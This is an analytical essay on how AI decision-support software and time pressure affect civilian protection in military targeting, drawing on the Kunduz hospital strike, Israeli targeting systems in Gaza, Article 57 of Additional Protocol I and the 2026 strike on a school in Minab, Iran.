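The commander who approved a strike can withdraw the order, the controller who cleared the aircraft to fire can cancel the clearance, and the crew can refuse if they doubt the target. A bomb dropped from 5,000 metres falls for about half a minute, and the crew can steer only some weapons away in that time. *Knock knock. Who's there?*, a news report from the 2014 war reposted by JfJfP, quotes an explanation that one munition "was in the air and could not be diverted".

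Israel said in 2014 that it abandoned air strikes when it detected civilians, and International Business Times reported that the military had published videos of such cases. The videos show that crews can stop in time, but the military chose which ones to release, so they don't show how often this happens. The UN commission used Israel's statement as evidence in other cases, including a strike that July that killed three children, all under 12, on a roof in Gaza City. It reasoned that if crews could recognise civilians before the strikes they abandoned, they could probably also have recognised these children.

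A gunship fires many rounds over several minutes, so new information can still save lives after the attack has started. The American gunship attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 is therefore a useful test of how fast a military passes on a warning.

### The attack on the Kunduz hospital

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in northern Afghanistan. The AC-130 is a large aircraft that circles its target and fires guns from its side. US investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised the figure to 42, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

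The Taliban had seized the city on 28 September. In its own review, MSF (2015) says it emailed the hospital's coordinates to the Pentagon and the US army in Kabul the next day, and that both confirmed receipt. The hospital was already on the American no-strike list. The Washington Times (2016) reports that an officer in an operations centre remembered seeing the coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack. Yet nobody included the list, which the official report describes as "available but not considered", in the plan for retaking the city.

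On the night of the attack, the gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), the American commander in Afghanistan, said the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need them, so the crew flew on to Kunduz. On the way, their electronic link failed, and they could no longer send video or receive messages. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training case based on the attack, notes that crews normally received missing information over this link during the flight.

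Afghan special forces planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters about 400 metres from the hospital, and the US commander on the ground gave the gunship crew the correct coordinates. But the crew had moved about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. Their sensors were less accurate at that distance, and the coordinates led them to an empty field. They looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital.

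Hickman (2016), the general who led the investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*. The crew later flew closer and entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the correct building. The camera operator said so and asked for confirmation before anyone declared the people below hostile. The navigator asked the ground controller for a better description but never told him that the coordinates now pointed to a different compound. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The crew decided that the hospital, which also had a gate on its north side, was the target.

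The controller could not see either building. He was passing on what Afghan soldiers had told his commander, and the crew did not know this. The commander approved the attack because he thought enemy fire had trapped the Afghan convoy near the headquarters. The convoy was still at the airfield, nine kilometres from its objective, and the gunship crew had been tracking it. Asking directly where the convoy was could have exposed the mistake.

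The crew had time to ask, because they watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing and saw no hostile act. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". They discussed how to attack people in the compound without damaging the building, but a different weapon would still have been aimed at the wrong target. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. The staff there had the no-strike list and the hospital's location, but did not notice that its coordinates matched those the crew had sent.

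The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m. At 2.19 an MSF representative in Kabul telephoned the American-led force to say that an air strike had hit the hospital. Officers then tried to find out who was firing at what. During the attack someone asked over the radio whether the trauma centre "to the south" was unharmed, and was told that all the fire was landing on or around the T-shaped building. That building was the hospital, which the person asking had assumed was somewhere else.

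At 2.33 an officer returned to the operations centre and told the staff, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The headquarters still did not order the gunship to cease fire. It contacted the ground commander, whose controller radioed the crew to stop at 2.38. By then the crew had fired 211 rounds, the last at 2.37.

About 18 of the roughly 30 minutes of firing came after MSF's first call. The Pentagon's training case says staff must verify such reports and that this took around 20 minutes. The headquarters had to verify the report before letting the attack resume, but it could have ordered a pause while it checked. One reason it may have hesitated, according to Campbell, is that staff there believed the troops on the ground needed the gunship for immediate protection, so a pause would also have seemed dangerous.

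MSF estimates that the attack lasted about an hour. The gunship's recordings are probably better evidence of when it fired, but MSF's phone log shows how slowly the news spread. At 2.52 a contact in the American-led force replied, "I still do not know what happened." At 2.59 MSF received the message, "I'll do my best, praying for you all."

Even a 20-minute warning would probably not have saved everyone. The hospital had 105 patients, and surgeons were operating when the attack began. Some patients in intensive care were on ventilators, and MSF says those who could not move burned in their beds.

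Haste contributed to the attack because leaving early deprived the crew of the no-strike data. But planners had left the list out days before, and the crew watched the hospital for almost exactly as long as they had gained by leaving early. According to CENTCOM (2016), fatigue after days of heavy fighting also contributed. Afterwards, the military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off and gave MSF's leaders a direct line to the command centre. Both changes give people the information they need in advance, so they don't have to look for it during an emergency.

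### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of AI in targeting reply that staff can use the minutes it saves to take these precautions, such as choosing a second aiming point, phoning residents or asking the controller another question. The Kunduz strike partly supports this argument. A program that compared every proposed target with the no-strike list could have flagged the hospital in seconds, if somebody had entered the coordinates the crew sent by radio.

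Stewart and Hinds answer that time is useful at every step of the chain, and quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". They also warn that a small error in one program's output can distort the next program's work, until nobody can trace where the final recommendation went wrong. The Kunduz strike supports their argument too. Ten more minutes at the end would have helped only if the crew had gone back to the step where they chose the wrong building. If software had chosen it, they might not have known there was a step to revisit.

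The people who make the checks may also never get the time that software saves. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, software translates an intercepted message and traces the phone to its owner, which could save hours of work. But the translation contains the words "launching soon", which triggers the emergency procedure that limits the analyst to three minutes. The human translator who could have checked those words is unavailable.

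The most direct evidence from real campaigns comes from Gaza, where the Israeli army seems to have used the time it saved mainly to produce more targets. Bo and Dorsey cite reports that the army used to generate 50 targets a year, while the Gospel can generate more than 100 a day. One Israeli source said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" because superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said the army sometimes avoided the extra work of locating a target precisely by shelling a wide area around a phone's rough location, killing civilians.

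These sources are anonymous, and they compare past output with what a new system can produce. The comparison does not show how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. But the testimony fits the account of the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, although his daily total may have allowed him much longer. The time saved did not go into longer checks when superiors rewarded only the number of targets.

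A long list of targets could make it easier to call off a doubtful strike, because staff can turn to another target. An Israeli officer described something close to this, saying that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", and that 36,000 more were waiting. But Bo and Dorsey argue that more targets will lead to more strikes overall because of action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. Both can be true, since an army may cancel a larger share of its attacks and still carry out many more.

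The American totals for the Iran campaign do not show how the military used the time that Maven saved. Records of how often staff changed a weapon, how long residents had after a warning and how many attacks commanders cancelled would be far more informative, especially if they covered the same headquarters before and after it adopted Maven.

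## What the law of war requires when time is short

The law of war requires attackers to take certain steps to protect civilians, and many of those steps take time, so commanders are not entirely free to decide how to use the minutes that software saves. The fullest list of these steps is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article sets no minimum time for any step, and several of its duties depend on what is possible in the circumstances. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether attackers may check less when their own choices have left them short of time.

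### The duties in Article 57

| Duty | What the attacker must do | Effect of a shortage of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Take care throughout military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects | No exception |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Less may be feasible |
| Means and methods | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians | Less may be feasible |
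| Proportionality | Refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | No exception, though the forecast may be rougher |
| Cancelling or suspending | Stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | No exception once the problem is apparent |
| Warning | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians | No warning needed if circumstances do not permit one |
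| Choice of target | If several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one likely to endanger civilians least | Applies only when a choice is possible |

The word "feasible" limits only the duties to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics with care. An officer with ten seconds may check less than an officer with ten hours, but neither may attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive.

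Verification covers both whether a kind of target is lawful and whether the attacker has found the right one. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) imagines staff who carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to fly too high to tell it from similar-looking civilian factories. Wolf argues that if the duty ended with the legal assessment, attackers could lawfully undo that work by identifying the target carelessly.

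The treaty binds only the states that have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they regard them as binding. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes a version of every duty in the table. Both governments accept the core duties to verify targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks. But the United States told the ICRC in 1991 that the duty to choose the less dangerous target was not customary law.

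The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives examples of ways to verify a target, which Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery captain and law student, quotes in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). The examples include checking the target against no-strike lists, observing it with a drone and reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals". Regular reviews are especially important when a campaign uses target lists prepared years earlier.

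### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

The United States and Israel have both joined a treaty on mines and booby-traps that defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers use much the same definition for Article 57. The legal scholar Queguiner explains that treaties on particular weapons merely apply the protocol's existing duties to those weapons.

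Military considerations can make a precaution infeasible even if it is physically possible. Wolf points out that this is unusual in the law of war. A state may never attack civilian homes on purpose, however great the military disadvantage of sparing them, but it may skip a further check on a target if the check would put it at too great a disadvantage. On his reading, a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which may be a delay, the need for extra staff or the escape of targets.

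The law is therefore likely to require more checking when the software is less reliable, and the same check can be compulsory with one system and optional with another. Wolf compares a system that wrongly marks two in every ten targets with one that wrongly marks one in 100. A measure that halves the errors would spare 100 people or buildings in every 1,000 marked from a mistaken attack with the first system, but only five with the second. However, the attacker makes the comparison this test requires, and commanders may be quicker to notice a missed target than a civilian they never identified.

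Lawyers judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances. The Pentagon's manual, in a 2023 revision quoted by Lawfare, requires decisions to be made "in good faith based on the information available at the time". Facts that emerge later do not make a decision unlawful. The discovery that the driver killed in Kabul was an aid worker therefore does not by itself show that the strike broke the law.

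Sincere belief does not always satisfy the requirement of good faith. Ezekannagha argues that good faith includes a duty to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable. The address of the aid office in Kabul, which staff could probably have looked up in minutes, therefore matters more to the legal question than what investigators learned afterwards. She also asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use software designed to reduce uncertainty could fall short of the requirement.

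The 2023 revision also changed what US forces should do when they are unsure whether a person or object is civilian. The original 2015 manual denied that customary law includes a presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The new text describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In announcing the change, the U.S. Department of Defense added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity wars. These statements are compatible because an officer may know enough after 20 seconds if the camera shows a rocket launcher, but has to treat the building as civilian if nothing points to a military use, however little time is left.

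### Haste that the attacker has chosen

An attacker can feasibly check less when an enemy is about to fire. It is less clear whether the same is true when the time pressure comes from the attacker's own headquarters.

Bo and Dorsey base their argument on the testimony from Gaza. They point out that the duty of constant care lasts throughout the fighting and requires armies to spare civilians as far as possible. Officers under pressure to produce as many targets as possible were working towards a different goal. Having a person approve each strike does not solve the problem, because at that speed that person may be unable to exercise real judgement. An army that knows its system is 90 per cent accurate knows in advance that about one selection in ten is wrong. Bo and Dorsey therefore find it very hard to see how staff working this way could comply with the law.

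Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that identifying and nominating targets are legally significant steps, and that software that performs them can limit or even exclude human involvement. They therefore object to the common view that decision-support software needs less regulation than autonomous weapons because it only helps people.

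Bo and Dorsey do not say how much time would be enough, and their account of Gaza depends largely on disputed testimony. But their concern about speed applies with or without AI. They also question how much armies gain from speed in cities, because critics say the theory behind the push for faster decisions was designed for settings such as air-to-air combat. If the gain is small, armies lose little militarily by slowing down, and more checks become feasible under Wolf's test.

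Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, contains the most direct statement of the rule that critics want. It argues that attackers cannot excuse skipping precautions by citing a lack of time that their own use of AI created. The briefing cites Dorsey and Bo's article for this point, not a treaty or a court ruling. Article 57 does not mention time pressure that attackers create for themselves, and no international court appears to have decided the question. The rule is still attractive, because without it an army could reduce its duties by employing fewer reviewers.

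The ICRC's position concerns doubt more than speed. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the ICRC tells commanders to call for more information if they have even a slight doubt about a target, and to order further reconnaissance if necessary. This supports Stewart and Hinds's case for tactical patience, although their post sets no minimum time. A 2021 legal analysis on the ICRC's blog also describes Article 57 as a careful balance between military and humanitarian interests, and slowing every strike might not respect that balance.

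Many military lawyers start from the demands of a large war. General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, recalled that the lawyer "always got a say" when commanders met around a map in Afghanistan, but warned that in a future war "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard" (Breaking Defense, 2021). Modirzadeh (2025), drawing partly on conversations with current and former legal advisers, studied how US military lawyers are preparing for a war against an opponent such as China. These lawyers think that prevailing legal expectations do not match the realities of such a war. They want to reassert the law on terms they consider workable, not to dismantle it.

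Ezekannagha makes the military argument in more detail, using the example of counterfire, in which artillery fires back at enemy guns. She writes that the law sets no minimum standard of precaution beyond what is feasible, so a battery that has to respond at once may take fewer precautions. But when commanders have more time and information, "the law correspondingly expects more". Software can also make more precautions feasible, so a faster system raises the standard.

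Shoker and Dorsey, who are among the critics, agree with her that technology can raise the standard by making further precautions possible. If the Pentagon's figure of a 97 per cent time saving is right, a check of the civilian surroundings that used to take an hour now takes less than two minutes. Commanders who could once say they had no time for the check would often have to do it, provided the result is reliable.

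Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that the standard will fall instead. Lawyers compare a commander's conduct with what seems reasonable in the circumstances, and very fast approvals may come to seem reasonable if they become normal. Both changes could happen at once if armies run every check that a machine can finish in seconds but gradually stop expecting the slower ones that need a person.

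Separating the officer's decision from the planners' resolves part of the disagreement. Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An officer with 20 seconds can do only what that time allows, and it would be unfair to blame the officer for the schedule. But the planners who set the schedule have the same duty, and they may have had days to add reviewers or shorten the list. The officer can therefore act reasonably while the armed force as a whole fails to take feasible precautions.

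### The same building with and without urgency

Suppose software marks a two-storey building as a rocket site and an officer has 20 seconds to review it.

In the urgent case, live video shows men on the roof raising a launcher that they could fire within a minute. The officer has time to see that the building has a military use, glance at the surroundings and read the result of an automatic no-strike search, but not to warn anyone or wait for a smaller weapon. Ezekannagha's reading would permit the strike if the officer acts in good faith and does not expect excessive harm. The ICRC's commentary would not require more reconnaissance if the video leaves no doubt. Bo and Dorsey's objection to quotas would not apply, because the enemy set the deadline. But if the officer knows that 40 people live downstairs and that the rocket is aimed at an empty field, the duty of proportionality probably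 forbids the strike, even with only seconds left.

In a less urgent case, the software marks the same building as a suspected rocket store, but nothing suggests that anyone will move the rockets soon. Headquarters nevertheless allows only 20 seconds for each review because it wants more targets. Bo and Dorsey would regard this as a failure of constant care, and Human Rights Watch would reject the deadline as an excuse. The ICRC's commentary would require more information if there was any doubt. Ezekannagha's reading also leads to a longer review, because more checks are feasible when there is no need to fire at once. Twenty seconds would be enough only if analysts had already studied the building properly and the officer was confirming that nothing had changed.

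The positions differ more when the urgency comes from both the attacker's choices and the enemy's reactions. Suppose headquarters has a list of 400 suspected stores and expects the enemy to empty them within two hours of the first explosion. Twenty reviewers splitting the list could spend 20 seconds on each store and finish in under seven minutes. If they spent 20 minutes on each store, they would need six hours and 40 minutes. If one label in ten is wrong and the longer review catches half of the mistakes, it spares 20 buildings.

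Under Wolf's test, how much that review would hinder the attack depends on when the staff do it. It could let most of the rockets escape if done after the first explosion, but might take only a few hours' work the day before. An army that chooses when to start a campaign will therefore find it hard to argue that surprise left no time to check its opening list of targets.

The main disagreement is over targets that staff find during the campaign. Military lawyers can point out that every hour of delay lets rockets disappear, which counts as a military consideration. Critics can reply that headquarters knew this would happen and could have assigned more reviewers or attacked fewer places at once. Article 57 allows both arguments, so the answer depends on how much the faster pace achieved and how many mistakes a longer review would have caught.

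### Precautions before the review begins

Many of the choices that determine whether 20 seconds is enough are made long before the officer sees a target. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them, because a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. He cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system", which can't be done in the last minute before a strike.

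For a system like Lavender, the army first chooses whether to use software or analysts to decide who belongs to an armed group. It then chooses the traits the software looks for and the score at which a person becomes a target. Wolf uses the published account of Lavender as an example without assuming that it is accurate. He explains that belonging to a particular WhatsApp group is only a sign that a person may be a fighter. Civilians can belong to the same group, and membership does not make anyone a lawful target.

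In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who show every chosen trait are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every trait. If the army lowers the threshold to nine-tenths of the traits, it finds more fighters but also wrongly marks more civilians. Changing the threshold is therefore a decision about verification. If Israeli officers lowered it on days when they had too few targets, as Abraham's source said, they increased the risk to civilians before anyone began a 20-second check.

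According to Wolf, measuring the error rate is itself a precaution, because commanders need to know it to judge which further checks are worthwhile. The reported sample of Lavender's selections did measure it, and one in ten was wrong. By the same logic, that result was a reason to add checks, but the sources said the army relaxed them after seeing it.

Wolf doubts that military operations usually leave an officer enough time to retrace how such a system combined its data. More realistically, the officer could look at some of the evidence and ask whether the result seems right, or check something the software had not considered. Confirming that a target is male, for example, adds new information but catches few mistakes. Planners who want a short review to be useful therefore have to decide beforehand what new information the officer will see.

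Armies also have to test a system before they use it. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot meet their duties unless they can foresee how a system will perform, and that using it in battle is no substitute for testing it beforehand. Shoker and Dorsey want armies to test the system together with its staff, screens and pace of work. AI companies mostly test their models in controlled conditions that reveal little about how people act under pressure. Swaroop's volunteers copied more of the AI's mistakes when they were hurried, an effect that a test without time limits would have missed.

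Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Bo and Dorsey note that decision-support software does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out that a review can also become outdated. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting, which Assaad and Dorsey think may call for a new review. They add that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the main problem was how the army used them.

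### Responsibility after a person has approved

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations whether the mistake began with an officer, a database or a program. Proving that an individual committed a war crime is harder, because prosecutors generally have to show intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly relied on a wrong label will usually not be guilty. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, does not list a failure to take precautions as a separate crime. A headquarters could therefore set an unlawful pace of strikes without any individual being criminally liable.

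Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders keep their legal duties whatever technology they use. What they knew, or should have known, is often decisive. A commander who has read that a system is wrong one time in ten, or that its data are years out of date, is in a weaker legal position than a reviewer who sees only a high-confidence label. Woodcock and Dorsey make this argument about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where analysts had reportedly warned about old data. They also fear that AI systems spread information across so many people and programs that investigators will struggle to work out who knew what.

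*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIGI, traces accountability back to the choice of training data, the testing and the incentives that reward speed. Ezekannagha similarly wants military units to name the people who maintain each system and specify who may change its no-strike lists and its settings for estimating civilian harm. She warns that units that neglect this work risk breaking the law systematically, even when individual commanders act in good faith. Investigators would then need to know who set the pace and the thresholds, as well as who approved the strike.

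## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

The deadliest reported strike of the Iran war hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab on the war's first day. American officials have told reporters that the military mistook the school for part of a neighbouring naval base because its target data was years out of date. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The building had stood there for years, so nobody had to decide within seconds whether to attack it, although critics cite the case as a warning about AI-assisted targeting.

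### What is established

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and a pharmacy next to it. Etemad Online (2026), the website of an Iranian newspaper, reports three missiles, the first at 11.20 a.m. and the second shortly afterwards. A copy of the Wikipedia article *2026 Minab school attack* instead gives a time of about 10.45 a.m., and a photo caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* refers to two attacks 40 minutes apart. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles and 95 people wounded.

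The war had begun that morning. According to an Associated Press (AP) reconstruction, summarised in The Independent's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), school staff were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children early when the missiles hit. Etemad reports that many of the pupils who died had taken shelter in the prayer hall.

The most careful counts of the dead almost agree. A fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156, including 120 pupils. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both figures and adds that 15 of the children were six years old. The prosecutor also listed 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which brings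 the total to only 155. Etemad's total of 156 includes a teacher's six-month-old fetus, which probably explains the difference. Airwars used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and family, and counted at least 157 dead.

Many early reports gave higher figures, such as 168 or 175. Iran had cut off the internet, and its own announcements were inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a 3 March announcement by the judiciary's news agency that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls. Those two numbers add up to 120, the prosecutor's later figure. The usual description of Shajareh Tayyebeh as a girls' school is misleading, since boys were among the dead and Etemad reports that 186 of its 403 pupils were boys.

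The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

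The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified an Iranian news agency's video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. Shalev notes that no other country in the war fires Tomahawks. The video does not show a missile hitting the school, but satellite images and other videos indicate that a precision strike damaged it at about the same time as the attacks on the base. By 11 March, American officials were telling reporters that the military's preliminary inquiry had also concluded that the United States fired the missiles.

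The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. On 7 March President Donald Trump said, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran", ProPublica reports. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. After The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran, Cooper denied that American munitions had hit any of the 38 sites other than the Minab school, according to Airwars.

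### What officials have told reporters

Almost everything public about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts point to five causes, and several could be true at once.

Old target data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. The New York Times, as quoted by Futurism, reported that Central Command officers "created the target coordinates for the strike using outdated data" from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service. Officials told the newspaper that bombing the school was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the inquiry found about the role of AI.

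An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the target database, so the correction never reached the people who needed it. Bloomberg reported the same thing in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The two reports may share sources, but their account fits the satellite images, in which the changes are visible by 2019.

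A second explanation is the number of targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Each came with large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old, and staff had too much to review. It is unclear whether the school was among the new locations. It may have been on an older list, drawn up when the building still belonged to the base.

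The third is reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation. Officials said Maven had helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and that some people at Central Command had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the problem at Minab. The headline is stronger than this evidence, because the same officials also blamed old data and staff cuts, and nothing they described shows that AI first classified the school as a military building.

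Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. That suggests the check was technically possible before the strike, but it might still have missed the school if it could not read the system that held the analyst's note.

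Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. Specialists can compare old and new satellite images of a site in fine detail, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Without one, reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since people may have failed to ask for the comparison partly because they thought the software would warn them.

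A fourth explanation is the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack. A larger team might also have missed the school, but its members would have been more likely than targeting staff to look for schools and clinics.

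The fifth is the most serious for the commanders. According to PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported in July that senior officers had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but the reporting is CNN's. The importance of this report depends on how specific the warnings were. A warning on the entry for this building would have given someone a reason to check it. If thousands of entries carried the same warning, staff may have learned to ignore it.

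The old entry was enough to cause the strike if nobody checked it, and the other four explanations are possible reasons why nobody did. Many of those offering explanations also have an interest in shifting the blame. Central Command's staff have reason to blame the software or the cuts, and Palantir has reason to blame the data.

### What the Pentagon has not released

In mid-March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a general from outside Central Command would lead a fuller investigation. American officials told Reuters that the investigation was an administrative process whose findings could be used for disciplinary action (Al-Monitor, 2026). The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the further delay was needed because the failures "went back years" and involved several layers (KEYT).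 Yet by early July the Pentagon had not asked for a review of the intelligence itself.

Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026.

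Without it, the public cannot tell who last reviewed the entry, when, or what images they saw. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and there is still no public answer. The public also doesn't know how long the approving officer had to decide. If the missiles came 40 minutes apart, it would also matter whether anyone was watching the site and could have stopped the later ones, as someone could have stopped the gunship at Kunduz.

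### Which clock failed

Spending only seconds on each strike approval is risky, but Minab is weak evidence of that risk. The school was a fixed building that would still have been there a day later, so the time from detection to impact did not matter. More time for the approving officer might not have helped much either. If the file showed a naval building, supported by old images, an officer would have found little more reason to doubt it in an hour than in a minute.

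The officer needed new information, such as a recent image or the school's website. Staff could have collected it in the weeks before the war, when nobody was waiting to fire, so the problem was probably a shortage of staff hours.

Comparing old and new images of a site and searching for it online might take an hour, though that is a guess. At that rate, rechecking 1,000 targets, about as many as American forces struck on the first day, would take 25 analysts a 40-hour week. The ten people once on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed two and a half weeks, and the one who remained would have needed 25 weeks. The full list of potential targets was longer than 1,000. But the United States chose when to start the war, and its military had spent years preparing the opening targets, so checking them looks feasible.

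Besides the staff cuts and the longer target lists, AI may also have reduced the time spent on each target. Staff who once spent hours vetting a list may have spent only minutes, expecting Maven to flag anything they missed. If so, automation bias would have led them to do nothing because Maven gave no warning.

A strong objection to blaming speed is that the database entry went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry. The wall had separated the school from the base for roughly ten years, and the analyst's note was at least six years old. A slower campaign with the same database could have hit the same building. To show that the faster pace made the difference, investigators would need to establish that staff used to recheck old entries before a strike and skipped this step in February. Bloomberg's sources suggest something like this when they contrast hours of vetting with minutes,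 but they do not say whether those hours had included comparing images.

The Minab strike therefore gives only limited support to the claim that removing deliberation time endangers civilians. It fits Stewart and Hinds's broader argument that time is useful at every step of targeting, because the missing check belonged to an early step. But time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the entry. The strike also supports the argument for more automation, because a program with access to both databases could have compared the entry with the 2019 note in seconds.

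A delay could also have saved lives even if no one had noticed the mistake. Teachers were already sending children home, so missiles arriving that evening would probably have hit an almost empty school. Stewart and Hinds count this among the benefits of more time. The planners could not take it into account because they did not know children were there. They would also have had a military reason to strike the base early, before its forces could disperse.

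### The war-crime finding and the American response

The UN mission's September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61) found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, says the finding covers both Minab and a strike the same day in Lamerd, where 22 civilians died. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

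The mission described the school as clearly identifiable and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, according to an AP report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion rules out two simpler explanations, a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. It also means that a collateral damage estimate, which covers only bystanders, might not have protected the children.

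"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, and its report is not legally binding. The mission called for full compensation for the victims. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

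The White House rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the Trump administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. In AP's account, neither response disputed the evidence about the missile or the target.

Lawyers have few doubts about the legal status of the two sites. Orenstein (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Fails* that the naval base was a lawful target. The school was not, and experts told The Washington Post that being beside the base, or even inside it, did not make it one. Hegseth alleged on 10 March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school used in that way can lose its protection, but the officials who have described the inquiry say the military hit this one because of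 old data.

Legal assessments of the mistake differ. In March the International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers, told the Human Rights Council that the attack was unlawful. It noted that the law forbids both direct attacks on civilian objects and the failure to take precautions. For Orenstein, the central question is what the law requires when intelligence turns out to be wrong. An honest mistake can be lawful, so the strike's legality depends on how carefully the Americans had checked.

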